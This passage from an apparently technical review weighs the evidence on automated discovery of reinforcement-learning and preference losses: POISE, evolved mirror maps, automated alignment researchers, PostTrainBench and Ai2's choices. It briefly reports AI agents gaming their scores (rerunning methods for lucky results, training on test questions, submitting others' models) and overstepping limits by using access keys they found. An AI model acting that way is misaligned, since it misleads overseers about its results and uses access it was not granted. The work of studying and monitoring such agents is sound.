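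A proxy is therefore most useful for rejecting losses and suggesting what to look for, provided that the final choice is based on a language-model experiment. It would also help to match the proxy to the target on properties that directly affect the loss, such as the range of log-probabilities and how much of the possible behaviour the data cover.

### Evolving the penalty for maths and code

Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond KL Divergence*, evolved mirror maps directly on a language model rather than on a robot. They kept the reward side of a group-based method fixed and changed only the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their baseline, Dr. GRPO, is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is 0.75 and each wrong answer's is −0.25, compared with 1.73 and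 −0.58 under GRPO.

Using Qwen3 1.7B, they compared the KL divergence with a hand-picked squared distance, a mirror map with random weights, and an evolved mirror map. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three seeds. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short Python problems, and the HumanEval scores come from models trained on MBPP.

| Penalty | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
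| Before training | 77.7 | 58.3 | 53.5 |
| KL (Dr. GRPO) | 81.2 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| Squared distance | 86.7 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Random mirror map | 85.1 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
| Evolved mirror map | 85.5 | 60.8 | 60.7 |

Evolution added little. The evolved map beat the random one by 0.4 points on GSM8K, about one standard error, and by 0.7 points on MBPP, which is three or four problems out of 500. The hand-picked squared distance beat both on GSM8K. The gain on MBPP also depends on when training stops. The evolved map's 60.8% comes from a checkpoint at step 950. In the log of one comparison, the evolved map scored 58.3% at step 900 and 59.1% at step 1,000, while the random map scored 60.1% and 60.0%.

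Yuan and colleagues consider steadier results the main benefit of evolution, since the standard deviation between seeds on MBPP fell from 0.6 to 0.2. Three seeds are too few to establish this, because even if the true standard deviations were equal and scores were normally distributed, the measured one would fall by a factor of three or more about one time in ten.

The search was very small for the number of parameters it had to tune. Each mirror map has 380, but each search step trained only 12 models, in six opposite pairs, so it could explore only six directions out of 380. There were 15 search steps, or up to 180 runs. Yuan and colleagues call these full training runs, but their settings list only 200 training steps per search run for maths and 100 for code, compared with 4,000 and 1,000 in the final experiments. On those figures, the maths search used about as much training as nine full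 runs. Short runs are also a proxy for full ones, and they favour penalties that help early in training.

The gain of 5.5 points from the squared distance is large enough to matter, but it may come entirely from a weaker penalty rather than from the penalty's shape. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.01, while the Bregman penalties had one of 0.0001. Half the squared distance between two distributions is never larger than their KL divergence, so if the squared distance used the listed Bregman coefficient, its penalty was at most a hundredth as strong as the KL penalty for the same change in the model. The random maps probably gave even weaker penalties, because their weights start at around 0.01 and multiply the already small coefficient. That would explain why random weights worked nearly as well as evolved ones. The models with the new penalties also wrote longer answers on GSM8K, as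 one might expect if they were freer to move away from the reference model. The paper doesn't include the run that would settle the question, one with the KL divergence and a coefficient of 0.0001.

### When evolution suits the problem

Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of finding reinforcement-learning algorithms under the same conditions. They trained neural networks by evolution or gradients, distilled the trained networks into other networks or formulas, and asked a language model, o3-mini, to propose code from a known starting point.

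The language model's proposed replacements for PPO's drift function did worst on the tasks used in the search and best on new ones. They stayed close to PPO, which already works on many tasks, while the evolved networks fitted their training tasks more tightly. Similarly, losses that excelled at the ant robot task failed on language models.

Goldie and colleagues also searched for an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. This search had more inputs, about 20 measurements of the state of training, and this time evolution was the only method that made good use of them all. When the language model's search began from plain gradient descent, it couldn't combine them into a rule that worked. Starting from Adam, a better optimiser, it produced a rule that generalised well but was almost the same as Adam. The model, o3-mini, dates from early 2025, and newer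 models may handle this better.

They recommend a language model when the algorithm has few inputs, a good starting point exists, and the user can tune settings on the new task. Evolution suits problems where the algorithm has many inputs and each trial takes little compute. This ranking is tentative because each method had only one search run per algorithm, and the language model's proposals benefited from learning rates tuned for their starting point in each environment.

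A preference loss takes four log-probabilities as inputs, the search can start from DPO, and each trial requires a lot of compute. By these criteria, a language model is better than evolution at proposing losses. Evolution could still supply the starting point for a language model's search. Goldie and colleagues suggest beginning from a formula distilled from an evolved network, but they did not test this.

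## Agents that redesign reinforcement-learning algorithms

The searches described so far mostly changed one part of training, such as the loss or the penalty for diverging from the reference model. A language-model agent can change several parts at once. It can also debug the code, run the training and read the logs to work out what went wrong. In the search that found DiscoPOP, GPT-4 received little more than a score after each trial.

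*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE (Policy Optimization through Iterative Search and Evidence), an agent system that starts from GRPO and looks for variants that make a small model better at maths. GRPO compares each of the model's answers with its other answers to the same question.

### How POISE searches

POISE keeps an archive with one entry for each algorithm it has tried. Each entry contains the proposal, code, training curves, test scores and a written reflection on why the algorithm did well or badly. It also links to the earlier algorithm that the new one modifies, so the archive forms a family tree with GRPO at the root. Gemini 3 Pro Preview does the reasoning at every stage.

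POISE starts each round by choosing three parent algorithms from its archive. It ranks the archived algorithms by a weighted sum of their overall score, their strength across the separate measures, their difference from other algorithms, and a prediction of how much their descendants will improve on them. The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. POISE favours parents for which this prediction is uncertain, because testing their descendants reveals more.

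For each parent, Gemini reads the reflection, a selection of other archive entries and some published research, then drafts several modifications. POISE ranks the drafts by logic, feasibility, novelty and expected improvement, and implements only the top-ranked one. It checks that the code matches the proposal and gives the agent a limited number of attempts to fix any mismatch. The DiscoPOP search had no such check, and some of GPT-4's losses did not do what their names described.

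POISE then uses every candidate to train the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on the same 5,000 problems with the same hyperparameters, using eight A100s. It scores each trained model on six maths benchmarks. The 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, each count for 20% of the overall score, and the other four benchmarks count for 15% each. Gemini compares the scores and training curves with the parent's and writes the reflection for the archive.

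In the main run POISE tested GRPO and 63 variants. The best variant, VM-AV-GRPO, scored 52.5 overall, compared with 47.8 for GRPO.

### What the winning algorithm changed

VM-AV-GRPO is four generations removed from GRPO. Its grandparent, BN-GRPO, divided rewards by their spread across the whole training batch instead of within each group of answers, and its score fell to 44.2. The next algorithm, AV-GRPO, reached 50.9 with what Xia and colleagues call analytic-variance scaling:

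$$\sigma_{\text{analytic}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i R_i^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_i R_i\Big)^2}.$$

This formula is a standard way to compute the group's standard deviation, which GRPO already uses. If one answer in four is right, the mean of the squared rewards is 0.25 and the square of the mean is 0.0625. The difference is 0.1875, and its square root is 0.43, the same value as in GRPO. The step that the paper labels a breakthrough therefore mainly undoes BN-GRPO's change.

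Compared with GRPO, AV-GRPO also sets a minimum for the standard deviation, penalises badly formatted answers more strictly, and rewards variety in the model's output less. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the gain comes from several coordinated changes.

The minimum standard deviation is unlikely to achieve its stated aim of strengthening the signal from rare successes. POISE samples eight answers per question, so if rewards are 0 or 1, the smallest possible standard deviation in a group with both right and wrong answers is 0.33. A minimum below 0.33 has no effect there, and a higher one would weaken the response to a single right answer. The minimum matters mostly when formatting penalties create small differences in reward.

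VM-AV-GRPO corrects a fault in GRPO, which can reinforce wrong answers when badly formatted ones lower the mean reward. Suppose one of eight answers is right and earns 1, five are wrong but well formatted and earn 0, and two are badly formatted and earn −1. The mean is −0.125, so GRPO would give the five wrong answers an advantage of +0.21 and train the model to produce more like them. VM-AV-GRPO averages over only the six well-formatted answers, for a mean of 0.17, and assigns the other two a fixed penalty. Leaving out a smoothing term, the five wrong answers then have an advantage of −0.45 and the right one has +2.24.

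The arithmetic is a good argument for the correction, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because VM-AV-GRPO also adjusts the penalty on wrong answers by their length and changes how training controls the variety of the output.

### How strong the evidence for it is

AIME 2025 accounts for 3.3 points of the overall 4.6-point gain. That exam has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 43.3% means that VM-AV-GRPO solved 13 problems instead of 8. It also solved one more problem on AIME 2024 and three more on AMC, another competition.

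For these three scores, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, that problem has a 48% chance of counting as solved, so the same model could score differently if tested again. If ten of the 30 problems were this uncertain, the score would have a standard deviation of 1.6 problems, even without variation between training runs. On the three benchmarks where the model gets a single attempt at each problem, VM-AV-GRPO's scores changed by +1.2, −0.4 and −0.1 points.

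The AIME 2025 result would be borderline even if POISE had tested only one variant. In the most favourable case, VM-AV-GRPO solved all eight problems that GRPO solved and five more, and a two-sided sign test on those five gives a p-value of 0.06. POISE picked VM-AV-GRPO from 63 variants, which makes the evidence much weaker.

The other variants' scores suggest that the winner, VM-AV-GRPO, is not exceptional. Only 24 of the 63 variants beat GRPO. The median score was 47.0, and the middle half lay between 45.2 and 48.4. For a normal distribution with that median and spread, the expected highest of 63 scores is about 52.5, which is what VM-AV-GRPO scored. Some of the spread reflects real differences, since some variants clearly damaged training and one scored 14.1. But Xia and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so nobody can tell how much of the spread is noise.

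The POISE paper describes the benchmarks as held out, and the model never trained on them. But POISE used scores on them to choose parents, and the winner is the variant with the highest score. Training GRPO and VM-AV-GRPO five times each and testing them on new competition problems would take ten runs, compared with 64 for the search.

The family tree offers indirect evidence about the noise. In 26 of 50 comparisons between parents chosen in the same round, the parent with the lower score later had the better descendant. Xia and colleagues take these reversals as support for keeping weak parents with potential. But we would also expect reversals in about half of the comparisons if a single score were a poor measure of an algorithm's quality. Xia and colleagues did not compare POISE with a random search on the same budget. In such a comparison, the language-model search for hotel rankings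 had no advantage.

In a smaller experiment, POISE searched for algorithms that shorten the model's answers without reducing accuracy. Six of the ten variants it produced gave shorter answers than GRPO. The best, DACE-GRPO, reduced the average length from 474 words to 336 and scored 51.7 overall. This 29% reduction is very unlikely to be sampling noise because it is averaged over many answers, but the gain in accuracy is as uncertain as before.

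DACE-GRPO rewards short answers only if they are correct, and it scales that reward by the share of the group that is correct. If one answer in eight is right, the length reward is an eighth of its full size, so on hard questions the model is trained mainly to be correct. Another variant, DCBE-GRPO, also limited its length reward to correct answers and reduced it on hard questions, but its answers became 33% longer and its score fell to 27.8. Small differences in design, or in the settings used with them, can evidently make training much less effective.

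### What changes when rewards are verifiable

POISE's rewards come from checking final answers, so its algorithms don't learn from human preferences. This makes the search safer in one respect, because an algorithm can't raise its score by exploiting a judge's bias toward a certain style. But the results may not apply to preference training.

VM-AV-GRPO estimates the standard deviation of rewards in a group as $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is the average reward. This is correct only if every well-formatted answer earns 0 or 1. Several other variants try to learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, since GRPO learns nothing when all the rewards are equal. This problem rarely arises when learning from preferences, because a reward model gives almost every answer a different score.

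Reward models cause the opposite problem. If two answers score 2.00 and 2.02, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, as if one were wrong and the other right. Setting a minimum standard deviation would help here, though it does little for POISE's mixed groups. An agent that searched with preference-based rewards might therefore find a different algorithm.

### Update rules without the usual parts

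POISE's variants remain recognisably GRPO. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to force a search away from known designs. They prohibited actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward to expect. They also prohibited temporal-difference learning and bootstrapping, which train such estimates partly on the network's own later estimates.

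A language model wrote new update rules by rewriting one component of an existing rule or combining two rules. To avoid combining near-copies, the program chose the second rule partly by how much its code differed from the first. It tested each new rule by training agents in 25 runs, with five seeds on each of five simulated control tasks. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100s, so a full search of ten generations used about 1,200 GPU-hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2's best rules scored 0.65 to 0.69, and Claude Opus 4.5's scored 0.37 to 0.47.

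Both winners learn to predict how the environment responds to actions and use the predictions to plan a few steps ahead. CG-FPD trains the agent to imitate its plans, while DF-CWP-CP adjusts the agent by differentiating through the predicted steps. The table compares them with the best of four standard algorithms on each task. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Used in search | Best standard algorithm | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
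|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | yes | 250 (DQN) | 241 | 261 |
| MountainCar | yes | −128 (PPO) | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | yes | −62 (DQN) | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | yes | 4,989 (SAC) | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | no | 95 (PPO) | 248 | 220 |
| Walker2d | no | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Reacher | no | −2.1 (SAC) | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Pusher | no | −25.5 (PPO, SAC) | −27.2 | −39.9 |

On two more tasks, every applicable method reached the maximum score. The better of the two evolved rules beat the best standard algorithm on three of the ten tasks, tied on two and lost on five. On Swimmer, which the search had not used, the lead is far larger than the variation between seeds. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, and Sygkounas and colleagues note that performance often fell before training ended. They also tuned the evolved rules' internal settings after the search, which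 may have given those rules an advantage over the baselines.

Sygkounas and colleagues tested one of the prohibitions by adding a value estimate, learned by temporal differences, to CG-FPD's planner. The algorithm's best scores fell on all three tasks they report, for example from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, though results varied less between seeds. The search had therefore not missed an easy improvement. But planning with a learned model is also an established idea in reinforcement learning, and they say that their algorithms recombine existing mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new form of update.

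### Agents and researchers on the same safety problems

None of these studies compared the agents with people working on the same task. Anthropic has come closer to such a comparison. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures. A month later, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced agents that study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic says these agents outperformed human researchers.

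In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a more detailed comparison, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a literature survey and a leaderboard. An agent described each method in a short paper before training, and a monitor checked whether the code matched the description.

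A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The score is a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve the model on one of them scores zero overall. A method that significantly reduces the model's general abilities is disqualified.

Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the ten faults. The table shows how the conditions differed.

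| | Agents | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five agents for up to 48 hours per fault | Up to 8 hours per idea |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per fault | 30 ideas for seven faults |
| Feedback | A score after every attempt | None |
| Cost of labour | About $4 per agent-hour | $150 per hour |

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. The labour of five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the agents' 150 training runs also used about 75 GPU-hours.

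Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. They also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If a benchmark has 200 questions and the untrained model gets half of them right, luck could add about ten points to the best score. That is far too little to explain the gap on deception, but enough to affect the comparison where the scores are close.

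The lack of feedback probably hurt the researchers more. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. With a geometric mean, one wrong setting can produce a zero. An agent would have changed the setting and tried again.

Two further results suggest that trial and error mattered more than the quality of the ideas. The best human idea and the best agent method on deception used the same core mechanism, training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure from the user. Chen and colleagues gave 30 new agent runs a human idea to start from, and those runs did about as well as 30 without one. A fairer contest would let researchers run 150 experiments too. At half an hour each, these would need a manageable amount of computing but take weeks of the researchers' time.

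### Whether the agents changed losses or data

The agents could change almost anything, including the loss, the data and the model's internal activations, but they couldn't use benchmark data or text from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues sorted the 1,601 proposed methods by their main type of training. Of these, 56% used SFT and 28% used preference optimisation with existing losses such as DPO, IPO and ORPO. Another 14% used self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the output it gives under better conditions, for example when no user is pressing for a particular answer.

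Agents working on the same fault usually chose the same approach from the literature. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Much of the novelty was in the training data. One sycophancy proposal uses the standard DPO loss with beta at 0.1 and builds its preference pairs from the model's own replies to a user who disputes its first answer. The chosen response in each pair keeps that answer, and the rejected one abandons it.

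Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions to find out whether the data or the training objective mattered more. The table shows the percentage of the gap that the best method closed, overall and on two of the three benchmarks.

| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback on users' work | Judging users' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with public data | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
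| SFT with any data | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| SFT and KL self-distillation with any data | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| Anything | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

Freedom to construct data didn't help on its own, but adding self-distillation raised the best score from 4.5% to 18.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data in this case. The geometric mean exaggerates the contrast. The scores imply plain averages over the three benchmarks of about 13% for SFT with any data, 28% with self-distillation and 36% without restrictions. Each row also comes from a single search, for one fault in one model.

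The agents' gain came from switching to another kind of training, and the results don't compare DPO with a close relative such as IPO. They therefore don't clearly conflict with Ivison and colleagues' finding that preference data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. The unrestricted agents often went beyond changing the loss and altered the model's activations to build a better teacher for self-distillation. The experiment supports searching over the whole training procedure, but offers little support for searching over loss formulas for the same preference pairs.

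When Chen and colleagues moved to a model close to production, they kept the training method constant and let Claude Sonnet 5 change only the data, so each trial took little compute. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The dataset used for that best version had only about 2,400 examples.

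### What the agents did to raise their scores

POISE used the same benchmarks to choose its winner and to report the results. For each fault, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The improvement on new benchmarks depended on using several benchmarks during the search. When agents optimised a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests, it closed the gap by 2% and widened it by 12%, respectively.

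In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week working on ten faults of a 32-billion-parameter model. The version with the highest combined safety score, 48, refused too many harmless requests and failed a check that the researchers had added in advance. Without that check, the search would have selected it over the best version that passed, which scored 22.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

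The check on general abilities could detect only large losses because its samples were small. The models' scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten main searches, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but each drop was within its margin of error, so the methods passed.

### Benchmarks for agents that train models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents carry out post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. An agent receives a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 GPU, and can choose any data and training method. Pairing each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks gives 28 tasks.

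In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained. The base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models to follow the expected format.

The agents beat the developers on a few narrow targets. One trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also has to do many other things. The agents were much weaker on the task closest to preference training, a creative-writing test in which a language model compares answers. The best agent average was 10.2%, compared with 70.2% for the developers' models.

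In one published log, Claude Opus 4.5 was trying to improve a model's Python programming. It started supervised fine-tuning on 203,000 examples, but the run timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, added a missing configuration file and trained again on 30,000. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. Most of the agent's decisions concerned data, time and software faults, and it used a standard loss throughout.

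Some agents broke the rules by training on test questions, submitting a model someone else had trained, or generating data without permission using access keys they had found. Rank and colleagues use a language model to detect the first two violations, and give those runs the base model's score.

Newer agents have closed more of the gap. Qwen3 4B, one of the four base models, scores 4.5% before training, and its developer's version scores 44.8%. According to *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base model's score to 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap on this model, while the best agent in March closed an average of 36% across all four. On the writing test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 37.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.6%, both below the 49.2% scored by the developer's version.

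Other groups have raised scores on the benchmark by giving agents more structure, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several of their systems. DataMaster organises the search for training data, ANDES generates new data in response to diagnostic reports, and AutoTrainess divides the work into explicit stages. All three improve the data or the workflow around training, where an agent can make progress without a better loss function.

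*DiscoGen* (2026) tests the discovery of algorithms more directly. Earlier collections of machine-learning tasks were small and had poor evaluation methods, so *DiscoGen* generates tasks automatically. It also provides a fixed set for comparing agents. Tuning an agent's instructions on more of the generated tasks improved its results on new ones. Contamination remains a problem because a language model's training text may already describe a task's data or a good solution to it. *DiscoGen* also leaves open how well the strongest models would do, and recommends testing them.

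## Which losses developers use

Developers of closed models seldom publish their training objectives, so the clearest evidence of which losses are used comes from open projects. The best documented are those of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that releases its training data and code along with its models.

### What open developers chose

Ai2 describes three generations of its methods in *Tulu 3* (2024), *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025). An outside group followed the Olmo 3 procedure in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how pre-training on text about AI affects a model's behaviour.

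| Models | Preference loss | Reinforcement learning | What the developers say about the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, November 2024 | Length-normalised DPO | PPO | Best of four methods in a trial, and simpler and faster than PPO for preferences |
| OLMo 2, January 2025 | DPO | PPO, then GRPO for the largest model | GRPO removed the need for a reward model |
| Olmo 3, December 2025 | DPO | OlmoRL, a modified GRPO | A separate reason for most changes to GRPO |
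| *Alignment Pretraining*, January 2026 | DPO | None | Follows the Olmo 3 procedure |

People designed every objective in the table. DPO comes from Rafailov and colleagues, PPO from OpenAI and GRPO from DeepSeek. Three of the table's four rows come from one institute and the fourth follows that institute's recipe, so the four choices of objective weren't independent.

Tülu 3 is the most informative case because Ai2 compared several methods before choosing one. It trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback with each method and averaged the scores over its benchmarks. One method was length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. Ai2 hoped this would reduce the bias towards long answers. With Ai2's beta of 5, a 50-token response gets the same multiplier as in ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1, and a 500-token response gets a tenth of that.

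| Method | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Ai2 chose length-normalised DPO because it was the only method that beat the SFT model. However, Ai2 made six runs with it and only one with ordinary DPO. The winning run made one pass through the data. With the same beta and learning rate but three passes, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4. The ordinary DPO run also made three passes, and the best length-normalised run with the same number of passes and learning rate scored half a point higher. Shorter training may therefore explain most of the winning run's lead over ordinary DPO.

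Ai2 chose DPO over PPO because it needed less compute. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO, and a run took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO. Ai2 acknowledges that more tuning might have improved PPO's results.

Comparing losses is even less practical with larger models. One DPO run at 70 billion parameters took 19 hours on 64 H100s, or about 1,200 GPU-hours. Ai2 reports a small search over learning rates at this size, with the loss fixed. On the final data mixture, changing the learning rate moved the average score by 3.2 points.

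*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) also compares DPO and SimPO directly. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on pairs of responses written by two small models. They used DPO for their main experiments and SimPO, with four settings, as a check. DPO raised the average score from 57.2 to 63.4, and SimPO to 62.4. Most of the one-point gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, where DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO 28.4. The average gap on the other ten measures is 0.3 points, which fits the small differences between tuned pairwise losses in controlled comparisons.

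### New data for an old loss

Ai2 changed its preference data more than its preference loss between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt, and Ai2 paired the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one. Ai2 published experiments with 14 mixtures of this data. Models trained on the final mixtures scored higher than those trained on UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.3 points at 70 billion.

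In the preference pairs for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response, the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, and nobody rated them. Ai2 treats the difference in ability between the two models as a more useful signal than the quality of either response.

An experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model supports this. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, because the model had already learned from better examples. DPO on the same responses, paired with the weak ones, raised the score to 72.9. Ai2 got this gain from a loss published in 2023 by changing what the pairs compared. It also tuned the learning rate and dataset size, and found that stopping early was important.

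*Olmo 3* notes that most recent open efforts to build reasoning models left out preference training, with Hugging Face's SmolLM3 as an exception.

### From preferences to checked answers

Ai2 introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in *Tulu 3*. The model does a task whose result a program can check, such as solving a maths problem or writing exactly three paragraphs. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a checking function.

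A correct answer gets a reward of 10 and a wrong one gets 0. Ai2 picked 10 in pilot experiments and didn't tune it further. It also tried adding a reward model's scores to these rewards, which made the results noisier.

At first, the new stage had little effect beyond the tasks it targeted. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8.

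By Olmo 3, the objective had changed. OlmoRL starts from GRPO and borrows from three 2025 papers. DAPO (Yu et al.) and Dr. GRPO (Liu et al.) are variants of GRPO, and Yao et al. proposed a correction for mismatched software.

| Change to GRPO | Reason | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Discard groups in which all answers earn the same reward | They provide no gradient | DAPO |
| Average the loss over all tokens in the batch | Averaging within each answer creates a length bias | DAPO |
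| Raise the upper limit on each update | Allows larger changes to a token's probability | DAPO |
| Stop dividing by the group's standard deviation | Division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions | Dr. GRPO |
| Remove the KL penalty | Leaves the model freer to change, without making training unstable | DAPO, Dr. GRPO |
| Reweight the loss token by token | The programs that generate and train on a response assign it different probabilities | Yao and colleagues |

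The fourth change reduces the extra weight that GRPO gives to right answers on hard questions. When one of eight answers is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.00 for each right answer when four of the eight are right. Without the division, the advantages are 0.88 and 0.50. VM-AV-GRPO, the best variant in the POISE search, kept the division that Ai2 dropped. Neither group tested that choice by itself on the other's task, so we can't say which is better.

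Removing the KL penalty is more surprising, because the derivation of DPO starts with it. In the Tülu 3 experiments, lowering the penalty usually let the model drift further and reduced its average score. A year later, Ai2 found that training without any penalty did not cause these problems. The training data may explain the difference, because a varied set of tasks may partly replace the penalty. When Ai2 trained an Olmo 3 model only on following precise instructions, its instruction scores rose but its chat scores fell. Mixing in other kinds of tasks prevented this.

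Verifiable rewards have shifted design effort to other parts of the objective, such as the weighting of tokens, groups and updates. Researchers still work by correcting faults in an existing method, as they did when they developed DPO's successors. They also try ideas that fail, such as a method for filtering overlong answers that Ai2 dropped because it didn't help consistently.

Ai2 could not test these corrections thoroughly because, according to *Olmo 3*, reinforcement-learning runs were too long and expensive to compare all the possible datasets and algorithms. Ai2 tested algorithmic changes mainly on maths. The final run for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days at first, and six after software improvements. In the Tülu 3 project, the final 8-billion-parameter reinforcement-learning run used about 520 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for DPO. In an automated search, a full-length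 trial on checked answers would therefore use several times as much GPU time as a trial of a preference loss.

Olmo 3's training also still uses preferences. About a fifth of its reinforcement learning prompts are general chat, for which Qwen3 32B scores each answer between 0 and 1. The separate preference stage, which uses DPO, still helps. In single runs on the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 70.1 with SFT alone, 72.7 with SFT and DPO, 71.9 with SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 with all three.

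### What training libraries offer

Many developers use a loss from a library instead of writing their own. They choose it by setting an option, and the library uses its default if they leave the option unset. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents the options in TRL, a widely used library for this kind of training. The table compares TRL with three other libraries: EasyDeL, torchtune (whose options appear in PyTorch's *DPOLoss*), and the model library of the chip maker Cerebras.

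| Library and date of documentation | Options | Default | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, August 2026 | 15 | DPO's logistic loss | yes |
| EasyDeL, June 2026 | 12 | DPO's logistic loss | no |
| Cerebras, October 2025 | 4 | DPO's logistic loss | no |
| torchtune, 2024 | 4 | DPO's logistic loss | no |

DiscoPOP is available in at least one major library, where users can select it by name. The list does not include figures on how often people use it. None of the models in the first table of this section used a discovered loss.

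TRL's description of DiscoPOP might lead developers to expect more from the loss than the evidence supports. According to the description, DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on film reviews, Reddit summaries and AlpacaEval 2, but DPO did better on most of the summarisation measures. The description also omits DiscoPOP's failures at high and low beta.

The four matching defaults are weaker evidence for DPO than four independent choices would be, because one early decision may account for all of them. Notes in the Cerebras and torchtune code say it is based on TRL, and EasyDeL's options have almost the same names as TRL's. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* already had the logistic loss as the default and the hinge loss as an option.

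Default settings spread in the same way. EasyDeL, Cerebras and torchtune all set beta to 0.1, the value Rafailov and colleagues used. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a far lower beta worked best for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. The best value depends on the data and the learning rate, so 0.1 isn't always wrong, but its popularity doesn't show that developers found it best for their own models. A developer who switches to another loss and leaves beta unchanged may get a poor result and go back to DPO.

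Reusing the loss from an existing recipe can be sensible. *Alignment Pretraining* focuses on pre-training, so it used a standard recipe of 2.1 million SFT examples followed by DPO on 150,000 preference pairs. A new loss would have needed tuning and made the results harder to compare with other models. In such cases, developers use DPO without first showing that it outperforms an alternative.

TRL also lets users train on a weighted sum of several losses. Its example follows a published method for models that handle images, and weights DPO at 0.8, a classifier loss at 0.2 and SFT at 1.0. Each mixture is a new objective, with weights that people set by hand or a program could search over.

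### Automation inside the laboratories

The largest developers say that AI systems do a growing share of their research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

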